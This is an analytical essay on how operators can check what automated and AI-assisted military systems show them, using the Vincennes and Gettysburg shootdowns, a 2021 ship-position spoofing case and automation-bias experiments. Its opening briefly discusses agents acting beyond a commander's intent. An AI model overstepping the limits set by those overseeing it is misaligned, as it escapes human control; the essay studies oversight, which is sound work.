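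Annett and Giordano, both at the National Defense University, would keep agents within clear boundaries as aids to human judgement, and they reject the commercial model in which autonomous agents drive the work. When a system does something that nobody programmed or anticipated and so goes beyond the commander's intent, they call it "insubordination by algorithm". They also value a commander's ability to slow things down. If opposing forces both use agents built for speed, their agents may react to each other faster than people can follow.

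The comparison with insubordination is only partly convincing. Commanders often want subordinates to do things the commanders did not anticipate, and many armies train officers to use their initiative within the commander's intent. A commander can question such an officer afterwards, discipline or promote them, and learn how far to trust them next time. With an agent, the commander needs at least a record of the information that led it to change its priorities, and has to know that it is still using the same model and memory as when the commander came to trust it.

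## Checking: what an operator can verify

A log of an agent's steps, or a track's history, can show how an item reached the map, but not whether it is true. To find that out, someone has to compare the item with evidence that does not depend on it. Operators also do several things that feel like checking and can take just as long, but don't test whether the item is true.

An officer who rereads the details of a track marked hostile may catch their own misreading, but will not notice that the software attached the wrong label, because the same label is on the screen both times.

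Asking the system to explain itself has a similar weakness. Suppose a language model's output labels an aircraft hostile because it took off from a military airfield, has not answered an identification request and is heading for the ship. If the software swapped the tracks of two aircraft ten minutes ago, it was the other aircraft that took off from the airfield, but the explanation will sound just as convincing. The explanation is still useful as a list of claims to investigate. To check the claim about the airfield, the officer can ask the radar station near it whether anything took off at that time.

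Agreement between screens that share a feed adds no evidence. The same can be true of agreement between operators, because three of them may all be repeating something they heard on the same voice circuit.

Whether evidence is independent depends on the claim the operator is checking. A second radar can confirm an aircraft's position, but not who is flying it. A pilot who sees the aircraft can identify its type without knowing its exact position. If one tracking program processes the returns from two radars, the same error can affect both.

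The evidence must also be able to come out differently if the label is wrong. Warships often hail an unknown aircraft by radio. Suppose 90% of attackers would stay silent, but so would 60% of airliners, because their pilots are busy or tuned to another frequency. Silence is then only 1.5 times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner, while a reply is four times as likely from an airliner as from an attacker. Five unanswered calls are weaker evidence than five independent observations would be, because a pilot on the wrong frequency will miss all five calls.

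### What a check requires

An officer needs an item's provenance to know which other evidence is independent of it. If a label came from a transponder reply, the officer can check it against a visual sighting rather than by rereading the reply. The officer also needs access to the underlying data, because a summary such as "two sources agree" doesn't show whether one source copied the other.

Operators often draw conclusions from a missing signal, such as the lack of a reply to an identification request, so they need to know whether their sensors are working. A missing reply is some evidence of an enemy if the receiver works, but almost none if it is broken.

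Time and skill limit what one person can check. Suppose a check takes three minutes and 60 new labels arrive in an hour. An officer who does nothing else can check 20. One who seldom works with raw sensor data will check fewer and may misread some of them. It makes sense to start with labels that could soon lead to something irreversible, such as a missile launch.

Two accidents on American cruisers, 36 years apart, show how these requirements can fail in practice. In both, people decided to fire missiles, but the mistakes began in the picture they worked from.

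### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew believed

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later, a missile from the Vincennes hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects radar, computers, displays and missiles. Its computers recorded what the radar measured and which tracks many of the operators selected. Rear Adm. William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, compared these recordings with the crew's testimony in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The recordings did not cover the consoles of the captain and his two main advisers, so nobody can establish what those three had selected.

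The recorded altitude rose from take-off until the missile struck. Several members of the crew remembered something different.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude the system recorded | Altitudes that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft, the highest it reached |
| 22 | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 | 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft; 7,700 ft |
| 10, at missile launch | 12,950 ft | 10,000 ft and falling; 7,800 ft |
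| 8, at impact | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft |

The record is strong because it has two separate sources. The ship's radar measured 13,500 feet at impact, and the airliner's transponder had reported 12,900 feet from its own altimeter three seconds earlier. The crew of another American ship, the USS Sides, also saw the aircraft climbing. Fogarty found that the airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit it, so at least one operator had apparently assigned a correct reading to the wrong time.

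Memory does not explain everything, because a petty officer began reporting a descent 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Fogarty suggests that the petty officer may have called out only the range, which listeners took for altitude, or misread his console and switched the two. Either mistake would produce a false report of descent, since the range of an approaching aircraft falls steadily. Navy medical specialists added that people under stress may unconsciously fit what they see to what they expect, which the specialists called "scenario fulfillment".

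Throughout its flight, the airliner's transponder sent the code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. But about three minutes after take-off, the ship's identification supervisor saw the code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, and announced a possible F-14 fighter. Intelligence reports had linked that code to Iranian F-14s.

The code appeared on a separate indicator, and the system did not always match the indicator's replies to a track. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the indicator kept accepting replies from the area around the airport, because an operator had to move the reception area by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The combat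 system never attached a Mode II code to the airliner's track.

The airliner's track number also changed, from 4474, which the Vincennes first reported over the data link, to 4131. About two minutes before the launch, an operator selected 4474 again and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the mistaken report that the airliner was descending to this reuse of the number. In its account, the captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of a US Navy jet.

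Some of the 1988 evidence fits this explanation. Two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, whereas the airliner was flying at about 380. Fogarty ruled out a track crossover on the data link, but he found that no two aircraft shared the number 4131, which would not prevent someone from asking about 4474. However, his published timeline, from which officials removed many entries, does not show the captain's question, and it gives only one altitude for the distant jet, 11,900 feet. The system certainly reused the number, but it is much less certain that this influenced the decision to fire.

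### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

The record does not support either of two accounts of how Aegis handled the airliner. While the inquiry was still under review, Time's *blaming men not machines* asked how the computers could have "mistaken" it for a fighter. Some later accounts say that Aegis identified it as an airliner and the crew ignored the identification.

Adm. William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that identifying an aircraft's type was "still a matter for human judgment". The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Operators entered the track's labels themselves. One classed it as "unknown, assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast, and another later tagged it as an F-14 on the large screen.

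Aegis had accurate evidence that pointed towards an airliner: a steady climb, a Mode III code and no military code. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on this evidence. But it could not exclude a fighter, because any aircraft can use Mode III, so Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner or as a fighter.

### The checks available to the crew

The crew tried to check the F-14 label in several ways, but most of the results would have been much the same for an airliner as for a fighter. The identification supervisor looked at the airline schedule, but the flight was 27 minutes late. The ship's receivers picked up no fighter radar, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. No American ship detected the airliner's weather radar either, so the lack of signals did little to show which it was.

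The Vincennes also sent repeated radio warnings but got no reply. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civil distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. A visual sighting would have identified the aircraft, but no fighter was close enough to make one.

The reported descent was much easier to check. Gen. George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the console in front of the captain's air-warfare adviser would have shown the altitude increasing. The console could be used to check the colleague's spoken report because its altitude reading did not depend on that report, although rereading a display cannot check the software's own output. The adviser later said he had no reason to doubt people he had found reliable. Rogers did not usually read his own console because he considered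 the operators better trained for it.

Three other people on watch supported the report of a descent. Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently, so their agreement may only have reflected the first report.

Other people doubted that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer on the Vincennes saw it climbing slowly, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Two crew members on the Sides took the aircraft for a regular flight carrying pilgrims and said they had told a senior officer, who did not remember hearing it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the captain of the Sides also thought it was an airliner but did not transmit his view because he assumed that the radar on the Vincennes gave a better picture. His own radar was valuable because it was separate, even if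 it was less capable.

Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether a check would have mattered. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, and he censured the adviser for not confirming it. Crowe recommended withdrawing the censure, and the defence secretary agreed. Crowe thought that the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy even without the F-14 label, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

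Crowe's argument is persuasive about the label, because without it the crew would still have faced an unknown aircraft flying towards them. It is weaker about altitude, which Fogarty called one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. Crowe was right that nobody can double-check every report in battle, but in the same endorsement he recommended that senior officers confirm important reports, such as a descent, that arrive just before firing. Checking only those reports is a much smaller task, and would have taken a few seconds on the Vincennes.

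The investigators needed several days to make the same comparison. A courier took the tapes from the ship on July 5, and a naval laboratory received them the next day and sent its first results on July 8. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. He had passed on the crew's version, and nobody in Washington had independent evidence to correct it.

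### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group in the Red Sea. At 11:25 p.m. UTC on December 21, it fired a missile at an American F/A-18 about to land on the carrier, and then another at a second F/A-18. The first crew ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

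Air Force Times gives the sequence of events from a redacted investigation that the Navy released a year later. The American aircraft took off to strike Houthi targets in Yemen at about 5 p.m. Link 16, the data link through which aircraft report their identity and position, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Those aircraft later flew back towards the carrier, but observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's team labelled the two F/A-18s "unknown" and then took them for anti-ship missiles.

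The ship's IFF equipment, which signals aircraft to send a coded reply, should have corrected that belief. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators describing several intermittent faults. The display could show old replies as current, omit replies sent in the encrypted military mode (Mode 5), or fail to match replies to tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, the network that shares radar measurements between ships.

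Two other sources were impaired. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a helicopter landing on the Gettysburg reduced the ship's radar coverage and that the radar on an early-warning aircraft had malfunctioned. At about the same time, the watch changed in the ship's combat information centre, where crews assess the air picture. The new operators did not know that the IFF system was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025).

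Operators could easily take a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. Suppose that over one night a ship's radar detects 100 friendly aircraft and five missiles, and that missiles never reply. If the equipment works and 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, seven contacts are silent, and five of them (71%) are missiles. If faults also hide half of the 98 friendly replies, 56 contacts are silent, and only 9% are missiles. A silent contact looks the same on the screen in both cases, so an operator who does not know about the fault will greatly overestimate the danger.

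### Why independent evidence did not reach the captain

There was evidence that night that the aircraft were friendly. Investigators referred to "multiple data points", The Washington Times reports. At 11:25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed blue tracks, the colour of friendly forces, where others had identified a missile. Someone then called "Stop shooting at us" on a voice circuit.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources. He says at least one operator on the Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the F/A-18. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the F/A-18 reappeared, the crew identified it as a missile. Another operator recognised the aircraft from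 its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier also said on the air-defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough for others to notice.

Eyer says that Mode 5 replies, electronic-warfare reports and the positions that aircraft send over Link 16 could all get stuck in the same program. Investigators later listed IFF and Link 16 position messages among the ship's deficiencies, which supports part of his account. The parts of the investigation quoted in the press do not confirm what he says about individual operators.

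If Eyer is right about the program, data from three independent sources had to pass through one place before anyone could use it. Suppose each source fails to show a friendly aircraft 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. A software fault that blocks all three 2% of the time would raise that to about 21 in 1,000. A crew that treats the sources as three separate safeguards would underestimate the risk of all three failing about twentyfold.

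An automatic safeguard had the same weakness. Eyer explains that the ship's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 request before a launch and will not fire at a target that returns a valid reply. If a fault keeps a friendly aircraft's reply from reaching the system, the crew sees an unidentified contact and the system does not block the launch.

The carrier's crew was expecting its own aircraft to land, so it had evidence that did not pass through the cruiser's computers. Officers on the Gettysburg were poorly prepared to use that evidence. The ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. Its crew had not helped plan the strikes, and many of them did not know when or how the aircraft would return. A returning aircraft's route and timing can be a good check on an unknown label only if the person checking knows the plan.

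Investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and judged that people at several levels could have prevented it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. That judgement is fair, because he had reason to know about the equipment faults. However, the screen lacked the information he needed, so paying closer attention to it would not have been enough.

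The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention the IFF system or Link 16. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also describes two malfunctions. But a senior Navy officer told reporters that the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and another said that the IFF problem affected other ships too.

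### When the sensors work and the contact is false

Both accidents happened without enemy deception, but an opponent can also feed false signals into equipment. A small boat with a large radar reflector may produce the echo of a bigger ship, and a false radio broadcast can make a merchant ship or warship appear where there is none. The software may process these signals exactly as its designers intended, so tests of the software will find nothing wrong.

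False satellite navigation signals can shift an entire picture. A ship's software plots each radar contact by adding the measured range and direction to the ship's own position. If a false signal places the ship five miles too far east, every contact also moves five miles east. The distances between them remain correct, so the map looks consistent. The ship's own broadcast position will also agree with the map, because both use the same satellite receiver. The crew could find the error by measuring the range and bearing of a lighthouse with radar and comparing the result with a chart. Jamming that blocks the satellite signal is easier to notice, unless the display keeps showing the last position as if it were current.

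In June 2021, someone falsified the positions of two NATO warships in the Black Sea. Public tracking data showed Britain's HMS Defender and the Dutch HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odesa at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, Russia's naval base in Crimea. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported in USNI News that live webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa. Because the webcams did not use the ships' broadcasts, they could expose a deception that a second website relaying the same position data could not have.

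Judging whether the voyage was plausible would not have been a reliable test either, because an opponent who invents a track has every reason to make it believable. A few days later, the Defender actually sailed through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russian ships and aircraft followed it.

Deception also makes honest signals less useful. Fogarty records that Iranian military aircraft had used every transponder mode, including the civil one, and had sometimes followed commercial air routes. Iraqi aircraft on missions to attack ships had followed air routes too. The crew of the Vincennes therefore could not treat Flight 655's civil transponder code or its position inside a civil corridor as proof that it was an airliner. The best checks against deception are those an opponent would find hard to counterfeit, such as a close visual sighting or a valid encrypted reply.

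### Changes to the display

Adding information helps only if the crew can notice and use it. The large screens on the Vincennes could show a track's label, course and speed, but not its current altitude. The smaller consoles did show altitude, but several people still reported or accepted a descent. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending". Crowe's suggestion seems better here, because an operator who sees only "12,000 ft" has to remember the previous figure to know whether the aircraft is climbing. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors" reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the devices that display critical information about approaching targets.

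Tags showing the source and age of each item would have exposed the mistaken transponder code. When the supervisor saw the military code, the airliner was 34 miles from the ship, about 13 miles closer than when radar first detected it. A tag reading "one reply, from the area of Bandar Abbas" would have shown that the code might belong to another aircraft. Fogarty proposed making the indicator follow the selected track automatically. That would prevent this mistake, but a tag could also reveal others, such as an old reply on the Gettysburg's display that looked current.

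Designers could mark observations and inferences differently in an agent's notes, and the same marking would help with labels that people enter. The F-14 tag on the large screen was an operator's conclusion from a single reply, but it appeared on the same track as a measured speed. If the display had shown the tag in a distinct style with its basis beside it, someone new to the discussion could have seen how little evidence supported it. The distinction is not always clear, because even a displayed speed is an estimate that depends on the software having joined the right echoes.

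A visible warning of sensor faults would probably have helped the Gettysburg's crew most. If every silent contact had been marked "IFF unreliable", the new watch would have learned of the problem without a spoken handover. But a system can warn only about faults it detects, and crews may learn to ignore a warning that appears several times a day. A test with a known answer would be more convincing. For example, the crew could regularly check that their own helicopter's encrypted reply reaches the screen. If it doesn't, a missing reply from another aircraft is poor evidence of a threat.

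Showing alternative explanations is harder. On the Vincennes, a display might have listed "F-14" and "airliner from Bandar Abbas", with the climb and the civil code under the second. This would have given the officer who suggested an airliner some support on the screen. But software that has wrongly excluded the true explanation will not list it. Reading several options for each of 200 tracks would also take longer than anyone has in a battle.

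Adding four kinds of detail to every symbol conflicts with Crowe's aim of a display that separated crucial information from the rest. One compromise is to hide the details until someone asks for them, but to show a few automatically for any track the ship is preparing to fire at. On the Vincennes, the screen would then have shown "climbing, according to radar and transponder" during the 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

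## Experiments on when people accept or reject machine advice

A display can show that an aircraft is climbing, but someone still has to notice this and give it the right weight. Experiments mostly test whether people rely on an automated system more or less than its accuracy justifies. Relying on it too much is called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides this bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an officer accepts a false hostile label. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when an officer overlooks a fast boat that the software never flagged.

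Algorithm aversion is rejecting correct machine advice, as when an officer dismisses a correct warning as another false alarm. Calibrated reliance is accepting advice more readily when it is more likely to be correct.

Accepting less wrong advice can mean rejecting more right advice. If software labels 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile and gets 90 right, an officer who accepts every label makes ten mistakes. A more sceptical officer might catch five of the ten wrong labels but reject nine right ones, making 14 mistakes. The sceptic may still be the better officer if accepting those five wrong labels would have meant firing missiles at airliners. Researchers therefore need to report both kinds of mistake, and commanders have to decide which is worse.

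Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace automation bias to users, system design and the organisation that runs the system. Their organisational examples include the US Army's Patriot crews, whose procedures favoured relying on the machine, and the British Post Office, which used data from faulty accounting software to help convict hundreds of its branch managers of theft and fraud. Most experiments examine only the individual user.

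### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course at the US Military Academy at West Point completed a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or younger and with some university education, who had completed the same exercise in 2022.

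Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary by comparing the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail with a guide. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds and some features were partly or completely hidden.

In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

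The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%.

Cadets also paid attention to the adviser's testing record. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated. Relying more on an "extensively tested" adviser is sensible if such descriptions are truthful, but it could not help in this experiment because that adviser was no more accurate than the other. Similarly, a watch officer who hears that a vendor has tested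 its software extensively cannot tell how accurate it is without knowing what the tests found.

Cadets changed their answer about as often after AI advice (6.5% of the time) as after advice from a human analyst (6.1%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The results may therefore reflect how cadets treat advice in general more than any special attitude to machines.

### What the West Point percentages count

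The 3.9% and 44.4% appear to cover all the easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But their analysis includes 516 trials, and 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of rounds would give about 524 before any such selection.

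The advice was right in about half of those trials, so nobody could follow wrong advice in them. In the wrong-advice trials alone, the estimated error rate is 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets still do much better, but their risk of accepting a wrong recommendation is about twice the 3.9% figure.

The figure for rejected advice changes more. If about 258 trials offered right advice, the 229 "rejections" would mean that cadets refused nearly nine out of ten good recommendations. More likely, cadets had already given the right answer in most of these cases and had nothing to change. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. At that rate, about 199 of the 258 recommendations would only have confirmed the first answer, leaving roughly 30 of the 229 as real rejections.

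This weakens the paper's conclusion that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Their historical example of aversion, the USS Vincennes, does not support the conclusion either, because Aegis never identified the airliner.

Cadets do seem to have been better than civilians at rejecting wrong advice, but the reason is unclear. Civilians got only 52% of the practice pictures right, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But in the statistical model, practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, and neither did knowledge of AI or trust in it. That counts against the idea that AI education explains the difference. Cadets may also differ from civilians in their military training,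 in how West Point selected them, or in how seriously they took the survey.

The three-year gap might also matter. The civilians took the survey in 2022, and people who had since spent three years catching chatbots' mistakes might have been warier of the advice. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, which is true of the pictures but does not address wariness of the advice.

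The Defense One headline "West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds" therefore overstates the result, because the experiment did not train anyone. Testing the claim would mean training half of a class and comparing it with the other half. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### A little knowledge of AI

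The civilians came from a larger study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which gave the same task to about 9,000 adults. They scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

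These figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the 25% is not an error rate. The 16% could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly during practice. When the AI corrected their mistakes, those with little background in AI ended up with the right answer about half the time, and those with the most did so nearly 70% of the time.

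People's own skill also mattered. Those who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. This is reasonable, and it suggests that an officer who seldom identifies aircraft unaided will rely more on the software.

The description of the AI's testing had little effect on people who already distrusted AI. Those with above-average trust were noticeably more willing to follow a well-tested system than an untested one. If crews react the same way, publishing good test results will do little to win over the sceptics, who may first need to see the system work.

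### Labels that made no detectable difference

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes an Australian experiment in which Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. Participants played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team, aimed a crosshair with a mouse and decided whether to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips the approaching person carried a weapon, and in others a camera or a phone.

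Some clips had boxes and labels, either correct or incorrect, that imitated the output of object-recognition software. Other clips had none. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied mainly on their own eyes, but add that participants knew the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

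In the sharper version of one set of clips, the published coefficients imply that participants made the right decision about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera, whom they usually shot. Correct labels could have prevented many of these errors but apparently did not.

A non-significant result is also compatible with a moderate effect. For the same clips, the margin of error around the effect of a correct label includes a shift of about ten percentage points in either direction when the decision is evenly balanced. A shift of that size would matter a great deal in a force that makes thousands of such decisions.

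The experiment resembles the work of an analyst who can look at the object inside a labelled box on drone video. It is less like the work of a watch officer who sees a hostile symbol on a radar track, because the officer has no image to check it against and may find the label much harder to ignore.

### Navy teams and the TADMUS display

The US Navy began its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme in response to the Vincennes shootdown. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996), Morrison, Kelly and colleagues first studied how experienced officers coped with existing displays. Under pressure, officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information.

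The researchers then built a display that left most decisions to the officers. One panel plotted a track's altitude and distance over time, so officers didn't have to remember earlier values. Another, called Basis for Assessment, listed the evidence for and against the system's assessment of a track, along with the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it, such as that an aircraft was carrying a weapon.

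Eight teams of Navy experts tried an early version in a simulator. Each team centered on a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting on the captain's behalf. Every team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new display added. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous contacts and little time.

Teams using the new display identified more of the critical contacts in the early and middle stages, but there was no difference by the end. They were also more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking each other for basic sensor data. The rules of engagement required teams to warn contacts and illuminate them with radar, but the display did not change how often they did either. Some of the experts who advised the researchers thought commanders might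 reasonably avoid such provocative steps, which may be so, but that explanation could justify almost any number of warnings.

The participants were real officers doing something close to their usual job, so the trial is more relevant to a warship than a survey would be. But Morrison and colleagues compared results with and without the display, and did not test what happened when its advice was wrong. The results suggest that officers use accurate information better when the screen organises it well. They don't show whether the officers would have noticed a wrong threat assessment.

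The trial also could not measure the effect of each panel separately. Officers mostly used the panels they could read at a glance. They rated Basis for Assessment as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read the panel, so it is unclear how much it would help in the last minute before a launch. They also asked to be able to override the system's threat assessments and priorities.

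### When the automation stops working

Other researchers have compared systems that do more of a person's work with systems that do less. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis that combined 18 such experiments from fields including aviation and process control. It ranked the systems in each experiment by how much of the work they automated, then calculated how closely that ranking matched people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1.

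More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34), and with poorer awareness of what was happening (−0.29). The pattern was strongest in six experiments comparing software that only analysed information with software that also chose or recommended an action. The figures in those experiments were +0.68 and −0.90, although the second appears to come from only two of them.

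In a command centre, that boundary lies roughly between labelling a contact and recommending what to do about it. The Maven Smart System does both. If the finding holds in command centres, staff who mostly choose from Maven's list of available weapons will be less ready to work without it than staff who still match weapons to targets themselves.

Caution is warranted because most participants were students, and the failures were breakdowns that people had to deal with straight away. A wrong identity label is harder to notice because the screen looks normal. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that results of this kind can predict performance in complex systems at all. They argue that such systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from experimental data, so they prefer to derive design principles from what researchers learn in complex settings.

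### The Air Force's DASH trials

In the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), held in 2025 and 2026, battle managers work with AI tools that propose responses to tactical problems. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the trials showed potential for faster and more accurate battle management. Col. John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the trials, said the AI systems had provided thousands of solutions. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports similar gains in speed and teamwork from a related experiment. By September, another DASH trial had followed (Edwards, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, 2026).

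Speed is a poor guide to whether people rely on the tools sensibly, because a team that accepts every recommendation without reading it will be the fastest. The number of solutions is also a poor guide to the human's choice, because software still has to pick the few that an officer sees, as with Agent Network.

To measure automation bias, a DASH trial would need to include some recommendations the organisers know are wrong, and record how often teams reject those and how often they reject good ones. Faster decisions would be much more impressive if teams did not also accept more wrong recommendations or reject more good ones.

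Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. But comfort alone is a risky goal, because training that makes operators equally comfortable with good and bad agents increases their trust without improving its calibration.

### Explanations and training

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs encourage people to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

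Such an effect is easy to miss in testing. Suppose 90 of 100 labels are right. Without explanations, officers reject 18 of the right labels and accept four of the ten wrong ones, making 22 mistakes. With explanations, they reject only four right labels but accept seven wrong ones, making 11 mistakes. A developer who looks only at the total will report that explanations halved mistakes. A commander whose main fear is firing on an airliner may care more that accepted wrong labels rose from four to seven.

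A panel such as Basis for Assessment might avoid this problem because it shows the evidence both for and against a label. That is a good reason to prefer it to a one-sided justification, but the TADMUS trial did not test the panel on wrong assessments. None of the experiments described here showed participants a percentage for how likely the advice was to be right, so they provide little guidance on how to display uncertainty.

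*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a planned experiment that would test training more directly. Eight six-person teams would use the new display after about five and a half hours of training, and eight other teams would have neither the display nor the training. The trained teams would take a computer course on decision-making and a short workshop on teamwork, then practise two scenarios. After each scenario, they would replay events on the display, see what had really been happening and discuss their mistakes.

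That last step is probably the most useful for calibration, since people can hardly learn when to trust a system if nobody tells them when it was wrong. The design could not show whether any improvement came from the training or the display, because the same teams received both. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but Johnston and colleagues ran those sessions to refine the procedure. Their paper reports the plan but no results for the comparison.

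### What carries over to a watch team

The experiments differ from a working watch in ways that affect how people treat advice.

| Experiment | People | Gave their own answer first | Some advice deliberately wrong | Worked as a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Yes | Yes | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | No | Yes | No |
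| Morrison and colleagues | Eight expert Navy teams | No | Not part of the comparison | Yes |

Some findings probably carry over to real operations. People who are good at a task depend less on advice, which is a reason to keep operators practising identification by hand. Experienced officers work faster and miss less when a display shows a track's history, and this should hold at sea because the limits of memory are much the same there as in a simulator. Groups will probably also differ widely, so a navy should not assume that its crews will behave like West Point cadets, or even like one another.

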